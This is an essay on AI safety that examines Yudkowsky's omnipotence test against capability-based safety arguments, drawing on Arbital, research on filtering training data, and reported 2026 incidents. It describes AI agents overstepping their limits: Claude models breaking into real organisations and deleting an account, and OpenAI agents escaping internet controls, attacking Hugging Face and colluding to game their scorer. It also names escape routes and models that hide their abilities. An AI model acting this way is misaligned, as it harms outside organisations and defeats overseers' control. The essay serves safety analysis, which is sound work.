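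The analogy is good in one respect. An AI that fails the test always has its dangerous ranking of outcomes, and the imaginary condition only reveals it.

A rocket bug usually has a known fix. *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI* explains why, drawing on its author's time at an engineering firm. Engineers there knew exactly what each subsystem was for: it had to output a certain measurement every so many milliseconds, with no more than a stated amount of noise and drift. When a part misbehaved, they could compare what it did with what it should do and correct the difference. Nobody can write a specification like that for an artificial general intelligence told to found, grow and run an innovative company. Arbital's page on the non-adversarial principle acknowledges that how to build an AI that never wants to fight its makers is an open problem.

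This reply changes what developers can do about the flaw, but the flaw remains. NASA can choose between a broken rocket, a repaired one and no rocket. An AI developer may have to choose between a flawed system and none. Yudkowsky's analogy gives an easily accepted reason to prefer the repaired rocket, but much less guidance on how to choose when there isn't one.

Every bridge would collapse under enough weight, and engineers don't treat that as a design flaw. They work out what the bridge can bear, post a lower limit and keep heavier lorries off. An inability argument with a wide margin resembles that posted limit, but the comparison fails in two ways. A bridge does nothing to attract heavier lorries, whereas an AI with a harmful aim could seek more money, access or computing power. AI developers also deliberately increase the load by making their models more capable.

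### A search that finds nothing

Yudkowsky also considers it a bug for an AI to search for a way to do harm or get past a safety measure, even if its designers strongly expect the search to fail. Arbital's page on the non-adversarial principle argues that designers' choices determine everything that happens inside the computer, so they are responsible for any computation that looks for ways to hurt them. At the very least, the search wastes computing power, much as a toaster would waste electricity if it had a tiny refrigerator to cool the bread it had just heated.

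The search wastes computing power, which costs money and electricity, but a developer might gladly pay for that in return for a useful model that has almost no chance of doing harm. The more serious worry is that the search might find a way to do harm that nobody anticipated. According to Arbital, an AI cut off from every network might send mobile-phone signals by varying how it uses its memory, or talk its operators into releasing it. The objection is then about how sure anyone can be of the AI's limits.

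The objection also doesn't apply equally to all inability arguments. Balesni and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A developer can argue that the model can't scheme because it lacks the necessary reasoning or awareness of its situation, or that it couldn't do serious harm even if it schemed and nobody tried to stop it. If the model can't scheme, it isn't covertly searching for a way to outwit its makers, and Yudkowsky's objection doesn't apply until a stronger model comes along. If the model can scheme but can't do serious harm, it may already be searching, and the developer is relying on that search to find nothing, so his objection applies in full to the model in use.

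### Doubt about the upper bound

His remaining and strongest reason is that it is hard to become extremely confident about the limits of what an advanced AI could do, and even a small doubt changes the calculation a lot.

Return to the weak model, with its 0.0005 chance of success. Suppose the developer is 95 per cent sure of that estimate, and that if it is wrong the model would succeed one time in ten. The real chance of success is then

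0.95 × 0.0005 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0055,

which is about eleven times the original figure. Multiplying by the 0.2 chance of an attempt gives 0.11 per cent, just over the threshold. More than nine-tenths of that risk comes from the one case in twenty where the developer has misjudged the model. To stay under the threshold, the developer would need the chance of such a mistake to be below about 4.5 per cent.

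Safety engineers have made the same point about other machines. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, argue that risk assessments for highly critical systems should account more explicitly for the chance that the assessment itself is wrong. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear power station as cases where assessments were badly wrong.

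Developers can also be wrong about what an AI wants. Suppose a developer is 98 per cent sure that its model would never attempt a catastrophe, and that in the remaining 2 per cent of cases the model certainly would. If the model had unlimited power, the risk of catastrophe would be 2 per cent, twenty times the 0.1 per cent threshold. To meet the threshold by relying only on the model's aims, the developer would have to be 99.9 per cent sure how the model would behave under conditions that nobody can create. At present it is easier to test what a model can do than what it would do with unlimited power, so it would be odd for a developer to ignore evidence about its abilities.

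Evidence that a system is unlikely to attempt harm is stronger when combined with evidence that it is unlikely to succeed. If the chance of an attempt is 2 per cent and the chance that an attempt succeeds is 0.55 per cent, the risk is about 0.01 per cent, even though neither figure would be low enough by itself.

The multiplication is valid only if the chance of success applies to models that would make an attempt, and such a model might have hidden its abilities during testing. Suppose the ability estimate is wrong half the time for these models. Their chance of success is then about 5 per cent, which brings the risk back to about 0.1 per cent, the threshold. Developers can't treat their two kinds of evidence as independent if one dishonest model could have spoiled both.

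### First line of defence and fallback

Yudkowsky's two stages of design use the formula's two worst-case assumptions in turn. While designers work on the AI's behaviour, they set the chance of success to 1. When they turn to fallback measures, they set the chance of an attempt to 1, and at that stage Yudkowsky accepts estimates of the AI's ability.

In his example, designers first make an agent that doesn't want to open unapproved communication channels. Then they put its hardware in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and check that there are no mobile-phone masts nearby. The cage would be useless against an omnipotent AI, but it only has to work against one with realistic powers, which can't break what people believe to be the laws of physics.

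Like this second stage, an inability argument is based on the assumption that the AI tries its best and has realistic powers. So Yudkowsky would have designers gather the evidence used in an inability argument anyway. He objects to relying on that evidence alone to show that the AI is safe.

Developers tend to reach the two stages in reverse order, because they can already demonstrate that a model is weak. The fallback may therefore be the only defence for a while. In the invented example, the chance of success could rise tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5 per cent, before the risk reached the threshold. The developer has until then to make an attempt less likely, add restrictions, or stop building stronger models. It would be reckless to use up that margin without working on what the AI would do, because that work has to happen before the margin runs out.

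### Gaps in power between parts of one system

In the comments under Arbital's entry, the main question in the exchange about subsystems was whether an unlikely danger is worth designing against. Paul, almost certainly the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, thought the answer depended on how plausible large gaps in power between subsystems are, which is an empirical question.

Another participant suspected that Paul expected some larger solution to take care of the problem, and asked him what mechanism would keep an AI safe if one subsystem greatly overpowered another. A further comment pointed out that Paul had said this situation was unlikely, not that it would be safe.

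In the disagreement between the omnipotence test and inability arguments, Yudkowsky asks what happens if the AI gets unlimited power, and the developer replies that it won't. The reply is relevant to how much risk people face, but it doesn't answer his question.

Garrabrant discusses the same problem under the name "robustness to relative scale". Suppose one part of an AI suggests plans and another checks them for problems. If the first part becomes much more capable than the checker, it may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses.

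A commenter on *Robustness to Scale* replied that people can often get strong evidence about relative abilities. Their own scheme needed only the assumption that one more gradient update, a small adjustment in training, doesn't make a model much better. Another commenter objected that suggesting and checking are different games, and that training on both might improve a model faster at one. The first commenter agreed that these asymmetric games are the interesting case and that such a weak assumption is rarely enough for them. adamShimi, however, saw no general reason to expect the parts of one system to differ greatly in power, particularly when developers train them in the same way.

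Paul's position is stronger for subsystems than for inability arguments as a whole. A developer owns both the part that suggests plans and the part that checks them, so it can test them against each other and measure the gap between them as often as it likes. But to show that an AI is too weak to cause a catastrophe, the developer has to compare it with everything in the outside world that it might attack or exploit, most of which the developer can't test.

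### When to assume the worst

One objection to the omnipotence test is that no AI will ever be omnipotent. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, addressed this kind of objection in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). He argued that people have several distinct reasons for assuming the worst case, that they often confuse these reasons, and that each one calls for a different answer when someone calls a scenario far-fetched.

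Sometimes people assume the worst because something is working against them. If an unaligned AI proposes actions and ten clever people check them for hidden dangers, it will probably find a harmful action that they miss. This is true even if harmful actions are rare, because the AI is looking for them. Shlegeris thinks Yudkowsky's attitude is basically right here, although he puts less weight on an AI suddenly becoming superintelligent during training and escaping through unknown physics. He thinks such an AI would more likely wait until its developers connected it to the internet to make money.

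In other cases there is no opponent, but most of the possible results are bad. Shlegeris puts training in this class. The process that adjusts a model's weights isn't trying to produce a dangerous model, so the risk depends on how common dangerous models are among those it could produce. If half of them were safe, there would be an even chance of getting a safe one. Shlegeris had confused this with the case of an opponent until shortly before he wrote the post.

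His distinction matches the two factors of the formula. P(attempts) depends largely on which model comes out of training, and people can estimate it as an ordinary frequency if they have the evidence. P(succeeds, given an attempt) is the chance of success when the AI is already searching for openings, so a single overlooked route can matter a great deal. Developers who make inability arguments should therefore be much more pessimistic about routes their red team missed than the number of known routes would suggest.

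Shlegeris's third reason is closest to the omnipotence test. When cryptographers invented ways for strangers to communicate privately, they assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message, though they knew that this is usually false. A method that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening, and if no method works, they learn that they must keep eavesdroppers away. Similarly, designers who imagine an omnipotent AI might find a design that is safe at every lower level of power. If they fail, they learn that they have to limit the AI's power. Like a developer who makes an inability argument, they then rely on a limit, but they know that they are relying on it and why.

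The rocket bug also illustrates another of his reasons, that many unlikely failures add up. He thinks a terrorist is unlikely to infiltrate the people who label an AI's training data, but that there are probably a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance of happening, and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 9.5 per cent. So a rocket can be dangerous even if its engineer is right that each possible failure is unlikely.

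People may also concentrate on bad scenarios because their work makes the most difference there or, as Shlegeris's colleague Ryan Greenblatt suggested, because plans in general tend to be too optimistic. Mary Phuong proposed a simpler division between two questions: when people should believe that things will go badly, and when they should concentrate on the cases where things do. The omnipotence test belongs to the second question. Yudkowsky doesn't predict that AI will be omnipotent, so evidence that an AI is weak doesn't refute him. That evidence answers the first question, which a developer faces when deciding whether to release a model.

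The main drawback of assuming the worst is that the problem may then have no solution. In the discussion of *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, one commenter noted that any solution good enough for the worst case is also good enough for the average case, since the worst result can't be better than the average one. The reverse doesn't hold, and even the best available solution to the worst case may be unacceptably bad. Commenters disagreed about whether that would be true of AI alignment. One thought that "don't deliberately murder your owner" might be a sensible thing to demand of a robot even in the worst case, though it remains to be seen whether anyone can achieve it.

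Another commenter expected most worst-case assumptions to make the problem impossible, and was more hopeful that many assumptions based on experiments would hold all the way to artificial general intelligence. If that is right, developers can learn something about the aims of future systems by studying present ones. They can then use an inability argument both to decide whether to release a model and to establish that it is weak enough to study safely while they find out what it would do with more power.

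## Which kinds of limit on an AI does the omnipotence test accept?

A design can pass the omnipotence test by not using unlimited power, so Yudkowsky does not object to limits as such. But people call very different AI systems "limited". One model scores badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Another runs on a computer with no network connection, and the developer of a third kept certain facts out of its training data. A fourth could act in some area but waits for permission. If all four became omniscient and omnipotent, only the fourth would still have its limit.

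### Internet access on a random Tuesday

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* separates three ways of getting good outcomes from an advanced AI. Direction means the AI wants to do the right thing in the area where it is acting. Limitation means the AI doesn't think or act in areas where its makers haven't aligned it. Opposition means people try to stop the AI from doing harm, assuming it would if it could.

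Suppose an AI gets an internet connection its makers never intended. A well-directed AI would use it to do good, because it wants good outcomes and understands which actions lead to them. A limited AI would do nothing with it, because its programmers haven't approved the internet as something for it to think about. If the makers relied instead on opposing the AI, by keeping it off the network and perhaps putting its processors in a Faraday cage, that protection is gone, and the outcome depends on what the AI wants.

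Arbital restates the omnipotence test with this example. While working on the main design, designers should think as if the AI will get internet access "on some random Tuesday". They should therefore build an AI that doesn't want to act in a newly opened area until a programmer does something to allow it, and they shouldn't count on finishing the alignment work before the AI gets online.

This version is easier to apply than the original. A developer can't make an AI omnipotent, but can give it a realistic simulation of the internet, or a closely monitored real connection, and observe whether the AI uses it.

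Limiting an AI can also be simpler to specify than directing it. To direct an AI, its makers have to give it exactly the right wishes about its shutdown button, whereas a limited AI doesn't think about the button at all. But a limited AI might break the button by accident, and it can't help anyone working in the areas it stays out of.

In a safety case, these limits would support different arguments. A developer would cite bad test scores or missing knowledge in an inability argument. A missing network connection is an outside restriction, so it belongs in a control argument. If the AI is then given a connection and doesn't use it, it still could, so the developer would need a trustworthiness argument, with evidence of how the AI behaves when it has the chance.

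### Approving plans and pausing

Arbital gives two examples of designs that would pass the test. In the first, the AI carries out only the kinds of plan that people have approved. The usual alternative is to list the features of bad plans and forbid any plan that has them.

Suppose an AI has 100 options, ten of them harmful, and its designers forbid those ten. If its power grows until it has a million options, a tenth of them still harmful, the ban covers only ten of the 100,000 harmful options. If the designers had instead approved 20 safe options, the AI would still be limited to those 20, however many new ones appeared. The designers would not have needed to estimate how powerful it could become.

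In practice, designers can't list every acceptable action, so the AI has to generalise from approved examples. Arbital recommends that it do this conservatively, so that strange new options don't count as approved. The designers have to approve the means as well as the aim. An AI that may "keep the building warm" is harmless while it can only adjust a thermostat, but an omnipotent AI could warm the building in many other ways, including harmful ones.

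The second design is an AI that pauses itself when it gains an ability nobody has vetted. It has to be able to notice the change, so the design relies on the AI having at least a certain ability. Yudkowsky objects to relying on an upper limit on what the AI can do.

An AI that became omniscient overnight would easily notice the change. Noticing could be harder for an AI that improved a little every week, if it paused only for gains above a certain size. Designers could avoid this problem by having the AI compare itself with the last version that people vetted, instead of with last week's.

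### Keeping knowledge out of a model

A model's weakness, lack of access and lack of knowledge can all end without any change in what it is inclined to do. Better supporting software may be enough to end the weakness, and one mistake in setting up a network can give the model access. Researchers can test how long a lack of knowledge lasts.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) from EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford did this with language models they trained from scratch. They tried to produce models that knew little about the biology relevant to weapons but were otherwise normal. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens of text.

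They first made a list of biological keywords. Their stricter filter removed any document containing at least two of them, or 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. In a less strict version, a second program rechecked the flagged documents in the final stage and restored many of them. This more careful checking used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

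O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions about harmless biology that stands in for dangerous knowledge. Each question had four answers, so guessing at random would score 25 per cent, but always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent. They therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also scored each answer separately, so that a model couldn't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this harder test and showed no loss of general knowledge.

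The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on about 24,000 scientific documents related to biological threats. This ran for up to 10,000 training steps and roughly 300 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two specialised chips. The filtered models remained resistant to learning it, whereas safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within several hundred steps or fewer.

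This supports an inability argument well, because a model that still fails after this much teaching probably lacks the knowledge, whereas one that only refuses to answer may have it. O'Brien and colleagues present the method as progress towards such arguments for models whose weights stay private.

The result changes when somebody supplies the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 summaries of biology papers and had another AI model write a question about each, intended to be hard for a non-expert to answer alone but trivial with the summary. Given the summary, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, which is further training that scrambles how a model processes harmful material, largely prevented this. But no model withstood an attack that combined extra training with the supplied text.

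So the filtered models know little about weapons biology, but they have no tendency to avoid it. If an AI suddenly knew every fact, the gaps left by filtering would be gone, and filtering would have little effect on how the AI used its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite other research in which filtering out toxic text didn't reliably make models behave better. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of the training documents, and fails for general tendencies such as willingness to help with harmful requests.

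The open-book result has limits too. The questions were easy for anyone with the summary, so the models showed only that they could read it, and planning a weapon takes far more than that. O'Brien and colleagues also note that if a person can search for the dangerous facts, a model that finds them adds little. This is reassuring if the model only looks things up, but less so if it can combine what it finds better than the person could. Their models were small and had not been trained to follow instructions. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from what it was allowed to learn.

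### When the user wants the harm

Yudkowsky wrote about a program that in some sense wants to hurt its makers, but in misuse the user has the harmful wish, and the model may be inclined only to do as it is told. The omnipotence test still applies, because a perfectly obedient omnipotent AI would cause a catastrophe as soon as one user asked for one. A chatbot that would help a terrorist if it knew enough therefore fails the test, even if its lack of knowledge makes it safe to release.

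Misuse also makes it matter who gives approval. Arbital describes an AI that doesn't use new options until its users approve them, but this gives no protection if the user is the terrorist. The AI has to refuse some requests no matter who makes them, or wait for approval from someone other than the person asking.

Refusal is harder to guarantee once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone can train the refusals away. Under the omnipotence test, restraint counts in a design's favour and ignorance doesn't, but in this case the ignorance can last longer. Strictly, a retrained model is a different program, and Yudkowsky's entry concerns the program as it stands. But his advice against relying on guesses about an AI's limits could equally apply to guesses about the people using it.

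O'Brien and colleagues rely partly on such a guess. They admit that 10,000 steps is not very much, since anyone able to run 100 could cheaply run thousands more. They expect good training data to be the obstacle, because the harmless data and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make, and dangerous data might be much harder to assemble. That may deter a small group with little money, but a government with a weapons programme would already have the experts needed to make such data.

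### Claude models that were online by mistake

In 2026, two developers found out what their models would do with unplanned internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations while taking capture-the-flag tests. The instructions said the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other.

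Anthropic found the three cases by searching 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It later found a fourth, from January, and disclosed it in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Each case involved a different model.

| Model | What it did to real systems | Did it realise they were real? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into an outside organisation's system and read one person's private information | It barely considered the possibility | It tried eight times to abandon the task, couldn't, and went on until its token budget ran out |
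| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took data from a company's system; in at least one run, deleted a user's account | Yes | It carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, then got into a security company's database | It considered this and argued itself out of it | It carried on |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Yes, late in the run | It stopped |

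To measure what these models could do, Anthropic had run them without the filters that block cyberattacks in its public products. It acknowledged that this is safe only if the test environment is properly closed off. As early as January, the environment was not properly closed off, but Anthropic did not discover this until late July. The first two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

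In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been misinformed and mistook real systems for part of the exercise. The model that stopped was also the newest of the three, which suggested more advanced models might behave better.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It identified two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a readiness to keep pursuing the task even when that could do harm.

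Part of the evidence came from rerunning the models from points in the original records, sometimes after changing what they could see. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69 per cent of reruns, counting even reading its pages as acting. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed this rate (about 67 per cent). A banner saying that access was forbidden cut it to about 23 per cent, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. The model usually stopped when it was told about a boundary, but it rarely checked for one itself. An AI limited in Arbital's sense would have treated the lack of permission as a reason to stop.

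Mythos 5 gave up only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. The internal model's good behaviour was partly luck. When Anthropic restarted that model from the point where it had backed away, it backed away again in only about 5.5 per cent of attempts.

These results don't settle what the models would do with unlimited power. An omniscient model would know which systems were real and who had given permission, so it wouldn't make the mistakes that Mythos 5 and the early Opus 4.6 made. In CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, described the model in the January case as fundamentally confused about its situation. Better knowledge might have made some of these models safer. But it wouldn't stop a model that knows the systems are real and carries on anyway,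 and more power would let that model do more damage. These models failed Arbital's version of the test, in which the AI simply gets online one day.

The incidents don't refute inability arguments either, because a developer who makes such an argument already assumes that no restrictions are in place. They count against treating a missing connection as a weakness of the model.

Anthropic concluded that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It also wrote that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail", which is close to what Yudkowsky asks of a first line of defence. It has since added monitoring that stops a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet.

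Training a model to stop can make it less usable, and Anthropic once decided against such training for that reason. Before releasing Mythos 5, it trained one version on exercises that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where the model earned reward only by accepting failure. It trained a second version without these exercises and also penalized it for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it for release. Anthropic now considers removing the exercises a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained on more of them averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10.

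A developer that built an AI to pause whenever it gained a new ability would face the same pressure, because each pause interrupts somebody's work. Newer Claude models have improved but are still not reliable. In a simulated test with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Before taking the action, the models always said, correctly in this case, that the test was simulated, so the figures may not carry over to real systems.

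### OpenAI agents that got themselves online

The Claude models found a connection that was already open. In the incident that prompted Anthropic's review, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this happened in July during internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI research model.

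OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from each other, worked together for days on tricking the program that scored their test. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators think the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked.

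Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the outside investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, but OpenAI's own report traces the behaviour to May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI plans stronger isolation, closer monitoring and more alignment training.

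This case supports Yudkowsky's objection to running a search for a way past a safety measure and trusting it to find nothing. Before July, someone at OpenAI could have argued that the agents had no route to the internet, but that argument would have covered only the routes people knew of, and the agents found another. The agents needed only realistic powers and a readiness to get around the controls, not a connection that appeared by accident.

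The case is weaker evidence of what such agents would want if they could do anything. They were pursuing a test score, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they wanted power for its own sake. An omnipotent agent that wanted only a good score could get one without touching Hugging Face, but it could also get one by controlling everyone who might correct the score, much as AIXI would seize its reward signal. The agents' conduct in July gives little reason to expect that they would hold back.

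At least one agent held back, though it had the same opportunity as the others. It worked out that another agent was probably behind malicious uploads to Hugging Face, judged this to be malicious, and declined to take part. A reader's comment on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* quotes the passage about this agent.

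## Is the test meant for every AI or only for those near or beyond human level?

It makes sense to ask what the models that broke into real organisations in 2026 would do with more power, but asking the same about a thermostat sounds silly. Yudkowsky doesn't list the systems that must pass the omnipotence test, so readers have to infer its scope from his wording and from the Arbital pages that explain his terms.

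### What "advanced" means

In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky applies the test to "an advanced AI" and doesn't mention human level. He then limits his policy for developers to "agents meant to act in the rich real world". His main reason for the test, that nobody can be extremely confident about the limits of an AI's power, also concerns "an advanced agent".

Under a companion principle, designers should start with an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone. Arbital's *Niceness is the first line of defense* applies this to "any sufficiently advanced Artificial General Intelligence", which suggests a system with abilities as broad as a person's. But the one-line summary of the same principle, on the page about the non-adversarial principle, refers to any "partially superhuman AI system advanced enough to possibly be dangerous". That covers many more systems, such as an AI that is better than people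 at breaking into computers but worse at nearly everything else.

Which AIs the test covers therefore depends on the word "advanced". In *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) defines it as capable enough that people have to think about the system in a "qualitatively different way from robotic cars". On its own, this definition is nearly circular, because an AI counts as advanced when it is capable enough to need the methods for advanced AI.

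Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* deliberately keeps the term "advanced" informal, but describes an advanced AI as one for which the special safety methods become relevant and which could be decisive in large-scale events. A reader asked whether a system needs both features and thought that either should be enough.

The page's main example is an AI that resists being switched off. To resist, the AI has to know that it is a computer program with an off-switch, and that being off would make its goals harder to reach. It also has to plan backwards from a goal through steps in different fields. A bee can build a hive and a beaver can build a dam, but neither can look at the other's work and design a stronger dam with a honeycomb structure. When Yudkowsky wrote the page, he thought AI systems that played chess or Go were limited in the same way.

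Arbital separates abilities that matter at some absolute level from those that matter relative to people. Knowing about one's own off-switch is in the absolute group, and an AI could know this while being worse than people at most tasks. Thinking of strategies that people can't foresee is in the relative group. So the wording supports a rule that begins when a system gains particular abilities, rather than when it reaches human level. A system might gain some of these abilities well before it matches people overall.

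### Three ways to read the rule

On the broadest reading, the test is an ideal for all software. Yudkowsky's comparison with rockets supports this, because he says correctly designed programs shouldn't explode the rocket, full stop. On Arbital's page about the AI safety mindset, he makes a similar comparison with OpenBSD, an operating system built for security. Its developers treat every bug that causes a crash, however exotic, as a security flaw, because a crash shows that the program can go outside the limits they set.

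The word "advanced" suggests a narrower rule that applies only above a threshold of ability. According to Arbital's *Advanced safety*, building a safe mind that is smarter than its makers is a different kind of problem from building a toaster oven that won't burn down a house. Some dangers, such as an AI deceiving its programmers, may not appear until the AI is advanced, so practice on weaker systems might teach developers little about them.

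The phrase "rich real world" suggests a third possibility, that the rule should be stricter for systems with a wider range of possible actions. Arbital's *Real-world domain* gives the example of a self-driving car. Its surroundings are messy and a deer might run into the road, but the car acts only by steering, accelerating and braking. If its software started running a hedge fund and hired a human driver with the profits, the software would be acting in the real world in Arbital's sense, where anything that works is an option.

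Yudkowsky also sets a stricter standard when the stakes are higher. He accepts that the developers of a word processor might not fix an exotic bug until a customer complains, provided that nobody uses the program for anything critical. He wants far more care with a space probe or a nuclear reactor's control rods, and more still with an advanced agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes reducing the risk from an AI by limiting its knowledge, the range of its actions or how far ahead it can plan. If those limits make a system less dangerous, it may be reasonable to hold its design to a looser standard.

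These readings disagree most about systems of intermediate capability. They also face a problem with simple systems, because it isn't always clear what it would mean for one to become omnipotent.

### From a thermostat to a superintelligence

Arbital defines the imaginary condition as one in which the AI becomes certain of the truth about every fact of interest and can directly choose any outcome that anyone could describe. This condition can change what a program does only if the program uses facts about the world, chooses between options, and has some way of comparing options it has never encountered.

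A simple thermostat turns on a heater when the temperature drops below a setting. Knowing every fact wouldn't change its behaviour, because it would still compare one temperature with one setting, and it has no instruction for choosing between outcomes. Yudkowsky asks what the code running now would do, so the thermostat passes because its code would do nothing new. A different device that *wanted* its sensor to read 20 degrees might do terrible things to keep it there.

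A chess engine is a harder case because it does search for ways to win. In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky distinguishes two kinds of chess. In real-world chess, a player could bribe or drug the opponent, or move pieces while nobody is looking. In logical chess, the board and the two players are the whole universe, and the rules are its laws of physics. An ordinary engine searches only through logical chess. With perfect knowledge it would play perfectly, and if it could choose any final position, it would choose one in which it had won. Neither would harm anyone, so the engine passes the test.

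Now suppose developers train a general-purpose agent to win chess matches, and give it a robot arm and an internet connection. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists some of this agent's options, such as bribing the referees or sabotaging the cameras to make the opponent seem to have cheated. Unlimited power has a clear meaning for this agent, and the agent would probably fail the test. The ordinary engine might still be the stronger player. The test's relevance depends on whether a program compares board positions or states of the world, and playing strength doesn't determine which it compares.

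A protein-structure predictor takes a protein's sequence of building blocks and outputs the shape the protein folds into. It makes a prediction without choosing between outcomes, so omnipotence would add nothing, and omniscience would make its predictions perfect. People could misuse perfect predictions, and the developers might have to restrict who gets them, but the developers would have no reason to fear what the predictor itself would do with power. A report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at the University of Oxford, similarly describes language translation as a safe service that could be superintelligent.

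Arbital gives the example of an AI that can predict protein structures, design new proteins, and solve engineering problems well enough to build machines out of molecules. Such an AI could change the world however badly it did at everything else, so it would count as advanced even if it was far below human level in conversation or law. An AI that could only predict protein structures couldn't design the new proteins or build the machines.

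Today's language-model agents are the most difficult case. Developers train a model to produce text, then connect it to software that lets it run programs, browse websites and keep working towards a goal. Because the agent uses facts about the world and acts on it, it makes sense to ask what it would do if any command it typed would work. But nobody wrote down how it ranks outcomes. Researchers could work out from AIXI's mathematical definition that it would seize its reward, whereas developers have to guess what a language model would do from its behaviour, which they can observe only while the model has ordinary powers.

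A model that only predicts text resembles the protein predictor, since perfect knowledge would only make it predict text perfectly. This is much less reassuring once somebody has given the model tools and a goal to pursue. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells the story of a builder who reasons that the system is only a text predictor and has no wants. The builder has also left deliberate gaps in its mental abilities and believes that they prevent it from doing unlimited harm.

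The last case is a superintelligence, which Arbital defines as an AI that performs better than every human on every cognitive problem. The laws of physics would still limit it, so it wouldn't be omnipotent. But its developers couldn't list what it was unable to do, and "assume it can do anything" would be a much better guide than any estimate they could make.

| System | What sudden omnipotence would change | If the test covers all software | If it starts at a threshold | If strictness grows with reach |
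|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Nothing | Passes trivially | Exempt | Ordinary product safety |
| Chess engine | It always wins on the board | Passes | Exempt, though superhuman at chess | Ordinary testing |
| Protein-structure predictor | Its predictions become perfect | Passes, apart from misuse | Probably exempt | Light, with attention to users |
| Language-model agent | It could complete any goal by any means | Unknown | Disputed | Strict if it has wide access |
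| Superhuman at everything | Less than for any other agent, because it is already so capable | Must pass | Must pass | Must pass |

Applying the test to all software is more reasonable than it sounds, because checking simple systems takes almost no effort. Anyone who understands how a thermostat or a chess engine works can see that it passes. The practical question is whether developers may exempt a language-model agent.

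Under Arbital's list, that would be hard to defend in 2026. The agents in OpenAI's July tests planned for days on different kinds of task, and one worked out that another agent was probably behind malicious uploads. They seem to have at least some of the awareness and wide-ranging planning that Yudkowsky had in mind. This doesn't show that they would resist being switched off.

An agent's actual connections also determine what it can affect, even if its developer didn't mean it to act in the real world. Anthropic intended its capture-the-flag tests to take place in a simulation, but the models reached real companies.

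A different objection is that the test requires developers to assume too much about trained models. In the comments on Arbital's page on the AI safety mindset, one participant accepted that designers should assume a program built to maximise something might do so extremely well. But he found it much more speculative to assume that training a model to do something impressive might produce a malicious superintelligence with its own aims.

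Another participant replied that evolution had already done something like the second. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, yet it produced humans, who care about many other things and need training even to understand what selection favoured. This shows that a search process can produce a mind whose aims differ from the standard it was selected by, but not how often training a language model does so. For the chess agent with a robot arm, the case for the test rests only on the first assumption. For a language-model agent, it rests partly on the second, so it is weaker, though the incidents of 2026 make it stronger than it was when the two argued.

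### Deciding that a system is exempt

A developer who exempts a model from the omnipotence test because it isn't advanced must already have judged what the model can't do, which is how an inability argument begins. If guesses about an AI's limits are too unreliable to support a claim that it is safe, they seem just as unreliable as a reason to skip the test.

Arbital's page on rich domains addresses this difficulty. A rich domain has too many possible strategies for people to search and no known rules that let them easily rule out a particular result. An unfinished note on the page says that people violate the omnipotence test when they build an agent because they believe they have found an exception to the rule that real-world domains are rich. Read strictly, this would rule out exempting the chess engine on the grounds that it can affect only the board.

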